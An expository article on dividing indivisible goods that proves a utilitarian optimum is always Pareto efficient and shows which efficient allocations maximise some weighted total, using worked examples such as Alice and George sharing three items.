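# Utilitarian optima, Pareto efficiency and ordinal efficiency in the division of indivisible goods

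## What is being divided, and what does Pareto efficiency mean?

The fair division of indivisible goods is a problem in welfare economics: deciding who gets what when several people have a claim on a set of items and each item must go whole to one of them. Heirs face it when an estate consists of a house, a car and a piano, housemates when they move into a flat with one good bedroom and two poor ones, and lecturers when they share out next year's courses. The Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania uses a software system called Course Match to allocate courses, and the website Spliddit offers procedures for assigning goods to individuals (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2022, in their survey *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*).

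Economists have several tests for a division. They can put a number on what each person receives and look for the largest total, or consider only the lowest number if they care most about the worst-off person. They can also check whether anyone could do better without someone else doing worse. If they know only how people rank the items, they need a test that doesn't use numbers. Much of the theory is about whether a division that passes one of these tests must also pass another.

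The problem is harder because no money changes hands. If a sister and brother inherit a house, with money she could take it and pay him for his share. Without money, whoever doesn't get the house gets nothing unless there are other items to divide. The two could also agree to draw lots, which would give each a chance at the house.

### Allocations and utilities

Suppose there are n people and m items. An *allocation* gives each person i a bundle $A_i$, which may be empty, so that every item is in exactly one bundle. Since each item can go to any of the n people, there are $n^m$ allocations. That is 8 for two people and three items, and 59,049 for three people and ten items.

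*Utility* is a number that stands for how much a person values a bundle. Amanatidis and colleagues set the value of the empty bundle at zero and assume that an extra item never lowers a bundle's value. In principle each person would have to put a number on every possible bundle, and ten items make 1,024 of them, so most of the literature assumes *additive utility*: the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items,

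$$u_i(S)=\sum_{g\in S}u_i(g).$$

If utility is additive, ten numbers per person are enough, one for each item. This assumption is false for items that work together, like a left and a right shoe, and for items that replace each other, since few people want a second piano as much as the first. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, imagines a person who values four items at 5, 23, 10 and 1 but the complete set at 100, where additive utility would give 39.

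The *total utility* of an allocation is the sum of everyone's utilities, and a *utilitarian optimum* is an allocation with the greatest possible total. Adding utilities requires assuming that one person's unit is the same size as another's. Endriss doubts that this assumption is always reasonable, since it may make no sense to claim that one person likes chocolate more than someone else likes pumpkin pie.

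### Pareto efficiency

Allocation B *Pareto dominates* allocation A if everyone is at least as well off in B and someone is better off:

$$u_i(B_i)\ge u_i(A_i)\ \text{for every } i,\qquad u_j(B_j)>u_j(A_j)\ \text{for some } j.$$

An allocation is *Pareto efficient* if no feasible allocation Pareto dominates it. Efficiency therefore depends on which allocations are feasible, since an allocation that is not dominated by any division of whole items can still be dominated by one that cuts an item in half.

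In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Edgeworth described a settlement between bargainers as one where each person's utility is as high as it can be without lowering anyone else's. In 1902, Pareto described a point from which no barter can raise the utility of both parties. Heo, Manjunath and Alva (2026) quote both passages in *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations* and suggest that "Edgeworth-efficiency" might be a fairer name than "Pareto efficiency".

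The test requires no comparisons between people, since each person compares only her own bundles in A and B. At least one allocation always passes it. Suppose we start from any allocation and, whenever another allocation dominates the current one, move to that one. Each move makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, so we can never return to an earlier allocation. Since there are only finitely many allocations, we must eventually stop, and we can stop only at an efficient one.

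### Rankings and numbers

A planner with *cardinal* information knows people's utilities, while one with *ordinal* information knows only their rankings, for example that someone likes the piano best, then the car, then the bicycle, but not by how much. The planner may have only rankings because people find it hard to express how strong their preferences are. Heo and colleagues add that, under certain regularity conditions, a procedure that gives nobody a motive to lie about their preferences can respond only to rankings.

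Endriss points out that the Pareto condition requires no numbers, only each person's ranking of the possible allocations. But a planner usually has rankings of single items, and how much she can do with them depends on what people receive.

An *assignment* is an allocation in which there are as many objects as people and each person receives exactly one, as with bedrooms in a shared flat. Each person's ranking of the objects then covers everything that person could get, so the rankings determine which assignments are efficient. *Paradoxes of Fair Division* (Brams, Edelman and Fishburn, 2001) gives an example with three people and three items: A ranks the items 1, 2, 3; B ranks them 1, 3, 2; and C ranks them 2, 1, 3. If A gets item 2, B gets item 3 and C gets item 1, everyone has a second choice, but A and C would both gain by swapping. After the swap, A and C have their first choices, and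 B could improve only by taking item 1 from A. Three of the six possible assignments are efficient, whatever utilities underlie the rankings.

A person's ranking of single items does not always determine which bundle she prefers. Under the assumptions Brams and colleagues make, someone who ranks four items 1, 2, 3, 4 from best to worst will prefer {1, 3} to {2, 4}, because she prefers 1 to 2 and 3 to 4. But she could prefer either {1, 4} or {2, 3}, and either item 1 alone or items 2 and 3 together. The last kind of choice is common, for example between a house and a car plus a piano.

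### Lotteries

When two housemates want the same room, they can toss a coin. Governments also use lotteries. The United States handed out homesteads in Oklahoma by lottery in 1901 and still awards some green cards that way.

A *lottery*, or random assignment, is a probability distribution over assignments. Economists usually summarise it as a table with a row for each person and a column for each object, where each cell gives that person's chance of getting that object. Every row and every column sums to one, because each person gets exactly one object and each object goes to exactly one person. Mathematicians call such a table a bistochastic matrix.

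Suppose that Ada is to have the sunny room with probability 0.7 and the dark room with probability 0.3, and Ben the reverse. With Ada's chances in the top row and the sunny room in the left column, the table splits into two certain outcomes:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}=0.7\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+0.3\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

One toss of a coin weighted 70 to 30 therefore gives both housemates the chances they were promised. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, this works at any size, because every table of chances whose rows and columns sum to one is a weighted average of assignments. A planner can fix each person's chances first and then find a lottery that produces them.

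The planner can find the draw by repeated subtraction. She picks an assignment that uses only cells with a positive chance (there always is one), gives it a probability equal to the smallest chance among those cells, and subtracts that probability from each of them. This leaves at least one more cell at zero, and she repeats the step until every cell is zero. Larger tables can have more than one such draw. If three people each have a one-third chance of each of three objects, the planner can draw with equal probability from all six assignments, or from just three in which the objects rotate among the people. Both draws give the same table, but their possible outcomes differ.

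To put a value on a lottery, the standard theory multiplies the value of each object by the chance of getting it and adds up the results. If $\pi_{ia}$ is person i's chance of object a, her *expected utility* is

$$u_i(\pi_i)=\sum_a \pi_{ia}\,u_i(a).$$

If Ada values the sunny room at 10 and the dark one at 4, her expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. It depends only on her own row. The definitions of domination and efficiency carry over to lotteries, with expected utilities in place of utilities.

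A person's ranking of objects does not always determine which lottery she prefers. Suppose she prefers a to b and b to c, and can have either b for certain or a fair coin toss between a and c. If her values are 10, 9 and 0, she takes b, which is worth 9 to her, over the toss, which is worth 5. If her values are 10, 1 and 0, she takes the toss, even though her ranking is the same. So even when each person gets one object, rankings no longer settle efficiency once lotteries are allowed. Economists who have only rankings use a separate criterion, ordinal efficiency, which compares people's chances of getting their higher choices.

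### Alice, George and three items

For example, Alice and George are to divide three items, x, y and z, and either may receive any number of them. Alice ranks them x, y, z, and George ranks them x, z, y. Each values their first choice at 3, their second at 2 and their third at 1, and utility is additive.

Brams and colleagues score items the same way in *Paradoxes of Fair Division*. They give the worst item 1 point, instead of the 0 it would get in the usual Borda count in voting, so that every item is worth something to everybody. Brams, Edelman and Fishburn (2003) later call equally spaced numbers of this kind surrogate utilities in *Fair Division of Indivisible Items*. The scores imply that Alice finds x exactly as good as y and z together, since 3 = 2 + 1, but she has never said so.

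| Alice gets | George gets | Utilities (Alice, George) | Total | Pareto efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | nothing | (6, 0) | 6 | yes |
| x, y | z | (5, 2) | 7 | yes |
| x, z | y | (4, 1) | 5 | no |
| x | y, z | (3, 3) | 6 | yes |
| y, z | x | (3, 3) | 6 | yes |
| y | x, z | (2, 5) | 7 | yes |
| z | x, y | (1, 4) | 5 | no |
| nothing | x, y, z | (0, 6) | 6 | yes |

In both inefficient allocations, Alice holds her least favourite item, z, and George holds his, y. If they swap these items, each gains a point, so (4, 1) becomes (5, 2) and (1, 4) becomes (2, 5). In the other six allocations, neither person can gain without the other losing. At (5, 2), for example, Alice can gain only if George gives up z, his only item, and drops from 2 to 0.

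Neither of the two allocations that yield (3, 3) dominates the other, because both people are indifferent between x alone and y and z together. But suppose Alice held x and slightly preferred y and z together, while George held y and z and slightly preferred x. They would then trade, so the original allocation would be inefficient, even though neither person's ranking of the individual goods had changed.

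The allocation with the greatest total also depends on the scale of each person's values. If we triple George's values to 9, 6 and 3, his preferences don't change and the same six allocations are efficient. But the greatest total is now 18, from giving George everything, whereas before it was 7, from (5, 2) and (2, 5). This rescaling doesn't affect Pareto efficiency, which does not depend on comparing George's numbers with Alice's.

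Pareto efficiency has that immunity, but it leaves a great deal undecided. Six of the eight allocations are efficient, including the two in which one person takes all three items. Endriss observes that giving everything to a single person is efficient whenever that person is better off with every additional item, since any other allocation takes something away from her. (If Alice had no use for z and George wanted it, her keeping all three items would not be efficient.) Brams and colleagues therefore do not count efficiency on its own as a criterion of fairness. Efficiency gives no reason to choose between (6, 0) and (3, 3), and neither does total utility, which is 6 in both. The maximin criterion, which compares the lowest utilities, favours (3, 3). Because even the most unequal allocation can be efficient, economists also judge allocations by other criteria.

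## Why is an allocation with the greatest total utility always Pareto efficient?

Six of Alice and George's eight allocations are Pareto efficient, including the two with the greatest total utility. For any people, items and utilities, an allocation with the greatest total utility is Pareto efficient. Aziz, Kalinowski and colleagues (2015) call this a well-known fact and prove it in a few lines in *Welfare of Sequential Allocation Mechanisms for Indivisible Goods*, and Endriss sets it as an exercise.

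### The proof

Let A be an allocation with the greatest total, and suppose that some feasible allocation B Pareto dominates it. Everyone is at least as well off in B, so no term of the sum falls. Some person j is better off, so at least one term rises. Subtracting one total from the other gives

$$\sum_i u_i(B_i)-\sum_i u_i(A_i)=\sum_i\bigl(u_i(B_i)-u_i(A_i)\bigr)\ \ge\ u_j(B_j)-u_j(A_j)\ >\ 0.$$

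The middle inequality holds because every difference other than j's is zero or more. So B has a greater total than A. This contradicts the choice of A, so no such B exists.

For example, the swap that takes Alice and George from (4, 1) to (5, 2) raises their total utility from 5 to 7. An allocation that still allows a swap like this can't have the greatest total.

If several allocations tie for the greatest total, the proof covers each of them. The argument doesn't run backwards, though. Moving from (3, 3) to (5, 2) adds a point to the total but costs George one, so it isn't a Pareto improvement, and (3, 3) is efficient with a total of only 6. (Whether some other weighting of the two people would single it out is a separate and harder question.)

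Bei, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods*, define the price of a requirement as the greatest total utility of any allocation divided by the greatest total among allocations that meet the requirement. For Pareto efficiency this price is exactly 1, because an allocation with the greatest total is always Pareto efficient. Other efficient allocations can have much lower totals. When each person's values add up to 1, an efficient allocation between two people can have as little as about a third of the greatest total, and the worst-case ratio of the greatest total to an efficient allocation's total grows with the square of the number of people.

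### What the proof depends on

An allocation with the greatest total utility is guaranteed to be Pareto efficient only among the feasible allocations the planner compared. The utility numbers must also represent people's preferences, so that a person's utility rises whenever she becomes better off and doesn't fall unless she becomes worse off. There must also be finitely many people, because an infinite total can stay infinite when somebody gains.

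The proof doesn't assume additive utilities, so the theorem covers items that are worth more together, such as left and right shoes, as well as unrelated items. The items don't have to be divisible either. Many results in economics require *convexity*, roughly the condition that a mixture of two feasible outcomes is also feasible, which fails when nobody can have half a piano. This theorem holds for any set of feasible options. Camacho, Fonseca-Delgado and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized binary utility functions and fair allocations*, state it for chores as well as goods. With expected utilities in place of utilities, the same proof shows that a lottery with the greatest total expected utility is *ex ante efficient*, meaning Pareto efficient in expected utility.

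### Finding the optimum item by item

Additivity does help in finding the optimum. If utilities are additive, we can regroup the total by item instead of by person:

$$\sum_i u_i(A_i)=\sum_g u_{\text{owner}(g)}(g).$$

Each item adds its owner's value for it to the total, and moving one item doesn't change what the others add. So the total is greatest if and only if every item goes to someone who values it most, as Camacho and colleagues state. If someone else values an item more than its owner does, giving that person the item raises the total.

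With three people and ten items, the planner reads 30 values, one for each person and item, instead of comparing 59,049 allocations. Aziz, Huang and colleagues (2020) note in *Computing Welfare-Maximizing Fair Allocations of Indivisible Goods* that the work grows in proportion to the size of the table of values.

For Alice and George the table is short.

| Item | Alice's value | George's value | Goes to | Adds to the total |
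|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 3 | either | 3 |
| y | 2 | 1 | Alice | 2 |
| z | 1 | 2 | George | 2 |

The greatest total is 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. Alice and George value x equally, so there are two optima, (5, 2) if Alice gets x and (2, 5) if George does. Camacho and colleagues break such ties in favour of whoever has the least utility so far, but this rule doesn't choose between the two optima if the planner hands out y and z first, because each person then has 2.

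Giving each item to the person who values it most may not maximize total utility when utilities aren't additive. Suppose Alice values a pair of shoes at 10 and a single shoe at 0, while George values each shoe at 1, whether or not he has the other. Assigning the shoes one at a time gives both to George for a total of 2, but giving both to Alice would yield 10. The allocation worth 10 is still Pareto efficient because it has the greatest total utility, but the planner has to find it some other way.

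If utilities are additive, splitting items can't raise the greatest possible total. If y is worth 2 to one person and 1 to the other, giving each of them half contributes 1.5, the average of the two values, and an average can't exceed the larger value. The utilitarian optimum is therefore Pareto efficient even when compared with divisions that split items, which isn't true of every Pareto efficient allocation of whole items.

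### Other welfare functions

The proof requires only that the welfare measure goes up when somebody gains and nobody loses, not that it is a sum. A *welfare function* W takes everyone's utilities and returns a single number. Boadway and Bruce (1984) describe the strong Pareto principle as the condition that W increases in each household's utility when the others stay the same. Any allocation that maximises a welfare function that meets this condition is Pareto efficient.

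To see why, suppose B dominates A, and change the utilities from their levels in A to their levels in B one person at a time. Each change either leaves a utility alone or raises it, so W never falls, and it rises when we reach the person who is better off. So W is greater at B than at A, and A was not a maximum. (The half-changed lists along the way may not correspond to any allocation. That doesn't matter, because W is a function of numbers and we only need its value there.)

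One such function is a weighted total, in which we multiply each person's utility by a positive number before adding. If Alice's utility counts one and a half times, (5, 2) scores 9.5 and (2, 5) scores 8, so there is no longer a tie over who gets x. If it counts three times, even z adds more to the total when she gets it, and the optimum is (6, 0).

Other functions can rank a more equal allocation above one with a greater total. Suppose each person's penalty is 1 at zero utility and halves with every extra point, and let W be minus the sum of the penalties. The penalties sum to 1/32 + 1/4 = 9/32 for (5, 2) and 1/8 + 1/8 = 8/32 for (3, 3), so (3, 3) has the higher W despite its lower total utility. The same proof shows that (3, 3) is also efficient.

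### When someone's gain doesn't register

The extension requires W to be strictly increasing in every person's utility. Suppose the planner gives Alice a weight of 1 and George a weight of 0, and that z is now worthless to Alice. Her utility is then at most 5, the value of x and y, and she reaches 5 whether George gets z or she keeps all three items. Both allocations maximise the weighted total, but George's utility is 2 in the first and 0 in the second, so the second is not Pareto efficient.

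Some optimum of such a function is still efficient, provided there are finitely many allocations and W never falls when someone gains and no one loses. Starting from any optimum, we can make Pareto improvements until none remains. These never lower W, so the last allocation is also an optimum. A unique optimum is therefore efficient. If there are several optima, the planner can ensure efficiency by choosing the one with the greatest total utility.

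The product of utilities, or *Nash welfare*, has a similar gap. Raising one person's utility strictly raises the product as long as everyone else's utility is positive, so when a positive product is possible, every allocation with the greatest product is efficient. But suppose three people divide a lamp and a hat. Alice wants only the lamp, George wants only the hat, and Ruth would like either. Someone always gets nothing, so every product is zero and all allocations tie for the greatest. These include giving the hat to Alice and the lamp to George, which is inefficient because both would gain from a swap.

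Maximising the product of utilities can fail to give a Pareto efficient allocation when every allocation leaves someone with zero utility, because every product is then zero. In *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019) solve this by finding a largest group of people who can all receive something they value, then maximising the product within that group. Any Pareto improvement would have to benefit someone outside the group, which would make a larger group possible, or someone inside it, which would raise the product, so none exists. The researchers consider such cases highly unlikely in practice, but the website Spliddit uses their rule and has to return a sensible result every time.

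### Efficiency is not an argument for the sum

Maximising any strictly increasing welfare function gives a Pareto efficient allocation, because any change that made someone better off and no one worse off would increase the function's value. This is true even of functions that favour conflicting allocations, so the theorem is not a reason to prefer maximising total utility to maximising another of these functions.

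Multiplying George's values by 10, like tripling them, moves every item to him and leaves the same six allocations efficient. Any factor above 2 is enough, because any increase breaks the tie over x in his favor, and he gets y once his value for it exceeds Alice's 2. Multiplying his values by 10 has the same effect as giving him a weight of 10. The optimum is efficient with either scale, and the scale only determines which efficient allocation is optimal.

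A planner who maximises total utility has to compare George's units of utility with Alice's, but not their starting points. Endriss explains that adding a constant to one person's utility in every allocation leaves the utilitarian ranking unchanged. The total also doesn't depend on how utility is spread between people, so, as he notes, 101 for one person and 0 for another ranks above 50 for each.

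In some settings the units of utility have a plain meaning. If the items are vaccines and a person's utility is her chance of survival, the total is the expected number of survivors. Aziz and colleagues give this example in their 2020 paper, and they also argue from repetition. Suppose one allocation gives two people utilities of 3 and 1, another gives them 1 and 5, and they draw lots for their roles every day. Each person averages 2 a day under the first allocation and 3 under the second, so both would choose the second. I think this is the best argument for maximizing the sum, because each person is weighing her own good days against her own bad ones, but it doesn't apply to an inheritance that a family divides once.

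Where the units have no such meaning, researchers often fix the scale by convention. Bei and colleagues set each person's value for all the goods together to 1, and on Spliddit each user spreads 1,000 points over the goods. This cancels George's tenfold increase, but it can also change the optimum. In an example from Camacho and colleagues, one person values two items at 10 and 10 and the other values them at 3 and 2, so the total is greatest when the first person gets both. Rescaled to sum to 1, the values become 0.5 and 0.5 against 0.6 and 0.4, and the first item moves to the second person. Both allocations are efficient, so we can't use efficiency to decide whether to rescale. Rescaling doesn't affect which allocation has the greatest product of utilities, since multiplying George's values by 10 multiplies every product by 10 and keeps them in the same order.

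### Efficient among which allocations, and by whose numbers?

A planner may restrict the feasible set, for example by requiring that everyone receive the same number of items, which might suit airlines sharing landing slots. The planner can no longer simply give each item to whoever values it most, but Aziz and colleagues showed in 2015 that a computer can still quickly find the equal-number allocation with the greatest total utility. By the theorem, that allocation is Pareto efficient among equal-number allocations, though it may not be among all allocations.

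Suppose Ada and Ben divide four items and each must get two.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Ben | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The greatest total utility under this rule is 24, reached when Ada gets a and b (worth 20 to her) and Ben gets c and d (worth 4 to him). But both would gain if Ada could trade a for Ben's c and d, which the rule forbids. Her utility would rise to 22 and his to 5.

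Fairness rules can also make the allocation with the greatest total inefficient, by limiting which allocations are allowed. An allocation is *envy-free up to one good* if nobody prefers another person's bundle to her own once we remove some single item from that bundle. Using computer simulations, Caragiannis and colleagues found a case with four people and ten items in which the allocation with the greatest total utility under this rule is inefficient. Two of the people could swap an item each and both gain without making the others worse off, but a third person would then envy one of them by more than the rule allows. Whether this counts as a loss depends on why the rule is there. If the law requires it, the planner could never have chosen the better allocation, but if she adopted it for convenience, she has given up utility that two people could have had.

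Efficiency also depends on the numbers that go into the sum. Suppose the planner mixes up Alice's and George's forms, so that Alice really prefers z to y and George really prefers y to z. The planner still gives x and y to Alice and z to George, for an apparent total of 7. Alice's true utility is 4 and George's is 1, and both would gain by swapping y for z. If George instead overstates all his values tenfold, he gets everything. This may be unfair to Alice, but it is efficient by his true preferences as well as his stated ones, because his ranking of the bundles hasn't changed.

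## Does every Pareto-efficient allocation maximise some weighted total?

If every person's weight is positive, an allocation that maximises the weighted total is Pareto efficient. But when items must stay whole, some Pareto-efficient allocations don't maximise the weighted total for any choice of weights. Any division that is efficient even when compared with those that split items or assign them by lottery maximises the weighted total for some positive weights.

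### An efficient allocation that no weights favour

Suppose Alice gets x and George gets y and z, so that each has a utility of 3. No other allocation of whole items dominates this one. Now give Alice's utility a weight a and George's a weight b, both positive. For (3, 3) to have the greatest weighted total, it must at least match (5, 2) and (2, 5):

$$3a+3b\ge 5a+2b,\qquad 3a+3b\ge 2a+5b.$$

The first condition simplifies to b ≥ 2a and the second to a ≥ 2b. Together they give b ≥ 4b, which is impossible if b is positive.

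A coin toss between (5, 2) and (2, 5) shows why. Alice has y and George has z in both allocations, so the coin only decides who gets x. Each person's expected utility is 3.5, so the toss has a higher weighted total than (3, 3) for all positive weights. That total is the average of the totals at (5, 2) and (2, 5), so at least one of those two also has a higher total than (3, 3).

We can also see this by plotting each allocation as a point, with Alice's utility on the horizontal axis and George's on the vertical. Points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. We maximise the total by sliding the line outward until it is about to leave the last of the points. The lotteries fill the *convex hull* of the points, the shape inside a rubber band stretched around them, and a sliding line always leaves that shape at its edge. The outer edge runs from (6,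 0) through (5, 2) and (2, 5) to (0, 6), and (3, 3) lies inside it.

The allocation (3, 3) is Pareto efficient among whole-item allocations because no other such allocation lies above and to the right of it, although the hull extends into that region. A welfare function with curved contours can still rank (3, 3) first, as the function with halving penalties did.

Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Characterizing Pareto Optima* that if nobody is indifferent between two objects, every Pareto-efficient assignment maximises some weighted total. Any such assignment would result if people chose objects one after another in some order. The planner can reproduce it by making the weights fall steeply along that order, so that each person's smallest possible loss from missing her favourite remaining object outweighs everything the people after her could gain.

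### With lotteries, weights always exist

Let U be the set of lists of expected utilities that the planner can reach with lotteries. U is convex, because a lottery between two lotteries is also a lottery. Let u* be a Pareto-efficient list in U, and let P be the set of all lists, reachable or not, in which everyone has more utility than in u*. P is also convex, and it shares no point with U, because a shared point would dominate u*.

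If two convex sets have no point in common, a flat surface separates them. This surface is a line if there are two people, a plane if there are three, and a *hyperplane* in general. So there are weights λ, not all zero, for which every point of P has at least as great a weighted total as every point of U. Points of P come as close as we like to its corner u*, so the weighted total of u* is also at least as great as that of any point of U. No weight can be negative, because if Alice's were, we could push the weighted total below any level by raising her utility within P without limit.

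Mathematicians call this surface a *supporting hyperplane* because it touches U at u* and leaves all of U on one side. Nisan's *Proof of fungibility theorem* (2013) gives a similar argument for any set of options that can be mixed. For Alice and George's coin toss, the supporting line passes through (5, 2) and (2, 5), and the two weights are equal.

Economists call such numbers Negishi weights, after Takashi Negishi, who used them in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (1960). He showed that a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of consumers' utilities, then proved that an equilibrium exists by finding weights at which every consumer can exactly afford the bundle she receives. Each consumer's weight is the inverse of her marginal utility of income, which is the extra utility she gets from a little more money. If an extra pound gives a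 poor consumer ten times as much utility as it gives a rich one, the rich consumer's utility has ten times the weight. These weights reflect how the market divides goods, and they give no reason to think the rich consumer's utility ought to count for more.

### Why a weight may have to be zero

The hyperplane argument guarantees only that no weight is negative. A weight can still be zero, as an example from Che and colleagues shows. Suppose Ada and Ben share a cake and a bottle of wine. Ada wants only cake, and her utility is her share of it. Ben's utility is the square root of his share of the cake plus his share of the wine. Giving Ada all the cake and Ben all the wine gives each a utility of 1. This is efficient, since Ben can gain only by taking cake from Ada.

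But giving Ben one ten-thousandth of the cake raises his utility by a hundredth, a hundred times what Ada loses. If his weight is a tenth of hers, the weighted total is greatest when he has 1/400 of the cake, and he still gets some at any smaller positive weight. Giving Ada the whole cake maximises the total only if Ben's weight is zero, and then the total is the same whoever has the wine.

With finitely many allocations and lotteries over them, U is a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. One person's gain per point of another's loss therefore has an upper limit, unlike with the cake. At (6, 0), George can gain at most 2 points for each point Alice loses, so (6, 0) maximises the weighted total whenever Alice's weight is more than twice George's.

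The general proof uses linear programming. Starting from an efficient list u*, look for a lottery that gives allocation A the probability $p_A$ and gives each person i an extra gain $s_i$, with the sum of the gains as large as possible:

$$\max \sum_i s_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_A p_A\,u_i(A_i)\ge u_i^*+s_i,\quad \sum_A p_A=1,\quad p_A,\,s_i\ge 0.$$

Since u* is efficient, the largest possible sum is zero. Every linear program that has an optimum has a *dual*, a second program with the same optimal value, whose variables act as prices on the constraints of the first. A point of gain for person i adds 1 to the sum, so the price $\lambda_i$ on her constraint must be at least 1. Because the dual's optimal value is also zero,

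$$\sum_i \lambda_i u_i(A_i)\le \sum_i \lambda_i u_i^*\quad\text{for every allocation } A.$$

So u* has the greatest weighted total, and every weight is at least 1. Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026) get the same result in *When One Good Is Not Enough* from Farkas' lemma, a basic theorem about linear inequalities. In *An Efficiency Theorem for Incompletely Known Preferences*, Carroll (2010) uses a related separation theorem for polyhedra for the case where the planner doesn't know people's exact utilities.

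For curved sets, Che and colleagues replace the single maximisation with several rounds. Each round keeps only the points with the greatest weighted total among those left. Some weights may be zero in the early rounds, but all must be positive in the last. A point is Pareto efficient if and only if it remains after some such series of at most as many rounds as there are people. With the cake and the wine, the first round gives weight only to Ada and the second to both, so Ben gets the wine.

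### Fractional efficiency and its test

An allocation of whole items is *fractionally efficient* if it remains Pareto efficient when items can be split or allocated by lottery. Splitting and lotteries are equivalent under additive utility, because half of x is worth as much to Alice as a 50% chance of getting all of it. By the result for polytopes, an allocation is fractionally efficient if and only if it maximises a weighted total with positive weights.

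Additive utility also lets us maximise a weighted total item by item. The test is therefore whether there are positive weights such that every item goes to a person with the highest weighted value for it:

$$\lambda_i u_i(g)\ge \lambda_j u_j(g)\quad\text{whenever } i \text{ owns } g, \text{ for every person } j.$$

Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi prove this for mixtures of desirable and undesirable items in *Efficient Fair Division with Minimal Sharing* (2019), and credit the underlying idea to Negishi and Hal Varian. For Alice and George, only the ratio of the weights matters.

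| Alice's weight divided by George's | Alice gets | George gets | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | nothing | x, y, z | (0, 6) |
| between 1/2 and 1 | y | x, z | (2, 5) |
| between 1 and 2 | x, y | z | (5, 2) |
| above 2 | x, y, z | nothing | (6, 0) |

When the ratio of their weights is exactly 1/2, 1 or 2, one item is tied and can go to either person. So four of the six efficient allocations are fractionally efficient, and the two that yield (3, 3) are not. In one of those two, Alice has x and George has y and z. She keeps x only if her weight is at least as large as his, but he keeps y only if his is at least twice hers, and no positive weights satisfy both conditions.

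With two people, the planner can list the items by the ratio of Alice's value to George's and draw a line somewhere in the list. Alice gets everything above the line and George gets the rest. If there are ten items with ten different ratios, only 11 of the 1,024 allocations maximise some weighted total. A similar gap appears in elections. *Fractional Pareto-Optimality in Multiwinner Voting* (2026) describes Pareto-efficient committees that share at most one member with any fractionally efficient committee.

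Requiring fractional efficiency can greatly reduce the product of people's utilities. Suppose three people divide two houses, each worth 100 to everybody, and three paintings. Each person has a different favourite painting, worth 1 to them and 0.9 to the others. Giving two people a house each and the third all the paintings yields utilities of 100, 100 and 2.8, with the greatest possible product, 28,000. This allocation isn't fractionally efficient, because the third person could trade another person's favourite painting for a share of that person's house worth 0.95 to both, and both would gain. In a fractionally efficient allocation of whole items, the product is at most 101 × 101 × 1 = 10,201, little more than a third of 28,000.

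Whether it matters that an allocation maximises no weighted total depends on what the planner can do. If Alice and George can share x or would accept a coin toss, (3, 3) wastes half a point each. Otherwise nothing is wasted, and a planner who considers only weighted totals will overlook an allocation that they might both prefer to an unequal one. The coin toss gives them equal chances but leaves one of them with 5 and the other with 2. It is worth 3.5 to Alice only if her scores measure her attitude to risk as well as how much she likes the items.

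Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi doubt that two siblings dividing three houses would agree to a lottery that gives each one house or two with equal probability. They suggest sharing as few items as possible instead. When n people divide desirable items, the planner can reach any fractionally efficient list of utilities with at most n − 1 sharings (an item split among three people counts as two sharings). Alice and George can reach (3.5, 3.5) by sharing only x.

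### Profitable trading cycles

Suppose again that Alice has x and George has y and z. If she gives him a third of x for y, she loses 1 point and gains 2, while he gains 1 and loses 1, so she is better off and he is no worse off. If she gives him half of x for y, each gains half a point. If the items can't be divided, she would have to give up all of x for y, losing 3 points to gain 2.

To find out whether such a trade exists, go around the cycle and, for each item, divide its value to the giver by its value to the receiver. Then multiply the results. For x and y this gives

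$$\frac{u_{\text{Alice}}(x)}{u_{\text{George}}(x)}\cdot\frac{u_{\text{George}}(y)}{u_{\text{Alice}}(y)}=\frac{3}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{2}=\frac{1}{2}.$$

If the product is below 1, the traders can choose the size of each piece so that everyone in the cycle gains. When everyone desires all the items, an allocation is fractionally efficient if and only if no cycle has a product below 1. The weights explain one direction. If each item is with someone who has the highest weighted value for it, no transfer can raise the weighted total, so there can be no profitable trade, because such a trade would raise it.

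Checking pairs of people isn't enough when there are three or more. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo own items a, b and c respectively, each worth 2 to its owner. Ada values b at 3 and c at 1, Ben values c at 3 and a at 1, and Cleo values a at 3 and b at 1. For any two of them, the product is 2/1 × 2/3 = 4/3, so they can't both gain by trading with each other. But if Ada gives her item to Cleo, Cleo gives hers to Ben and Ben gives his to Ada, the product is 8/27, and all three gain.

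For n people and m items, Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi show that a computer can check whether an allocation maximises some weighted total in a number of steps proportional to nm(n + m). Checking plain Pareto efficiency is co-NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case. A planner can also publish the weights, so that anyone with the table of values can verify that each item went to a person whose weighted value for it is highest.

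### Fair allocations that pass the test

In each of Alice and George's four fractionally efficient allocations, one of them envies the other. At (5, 2), George values his own bundle at 2 and Alice's at 4. Neither envies the other at (3, 3), so a planner here can avoid envy without dividing items, but only by giving up fractional efficiency. However, (5, 2) is envy-free up to one good, because Alice's bundle without x is worth only 1 to George.

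In *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations*, Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish (2017) proved that, for goods with additive utilities, some allocation is always both fractionally efficient and envy-free up to one good. Their procedure starts by giving each good to whoever values it most and setting its price at that person's value. From then on, each person holds only goods that give her the most value per unit of price. This condition is the weight test in another form, with each person's weight equal to the inverse of her best value per unit of price.

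If one person's bundle costs too much more than another's, the procedure moves goods between people willing to hold them at the current prices. When no such move helps, it raises the prices of the goods held by the person with the cheapest bundle and by anyone linked to her through possible trades, which amounts to raising those people's weights. It stops when, within a small tolerance, everyone's bundle costs at least as much as any other person's bundle without its most expensive good. For Alice and George, the starting prices are 3, 2 and 2. If Alice gets x, the rest of her bundle costs 2, the same as George's, so the procedure stops immediately with (5, 2).

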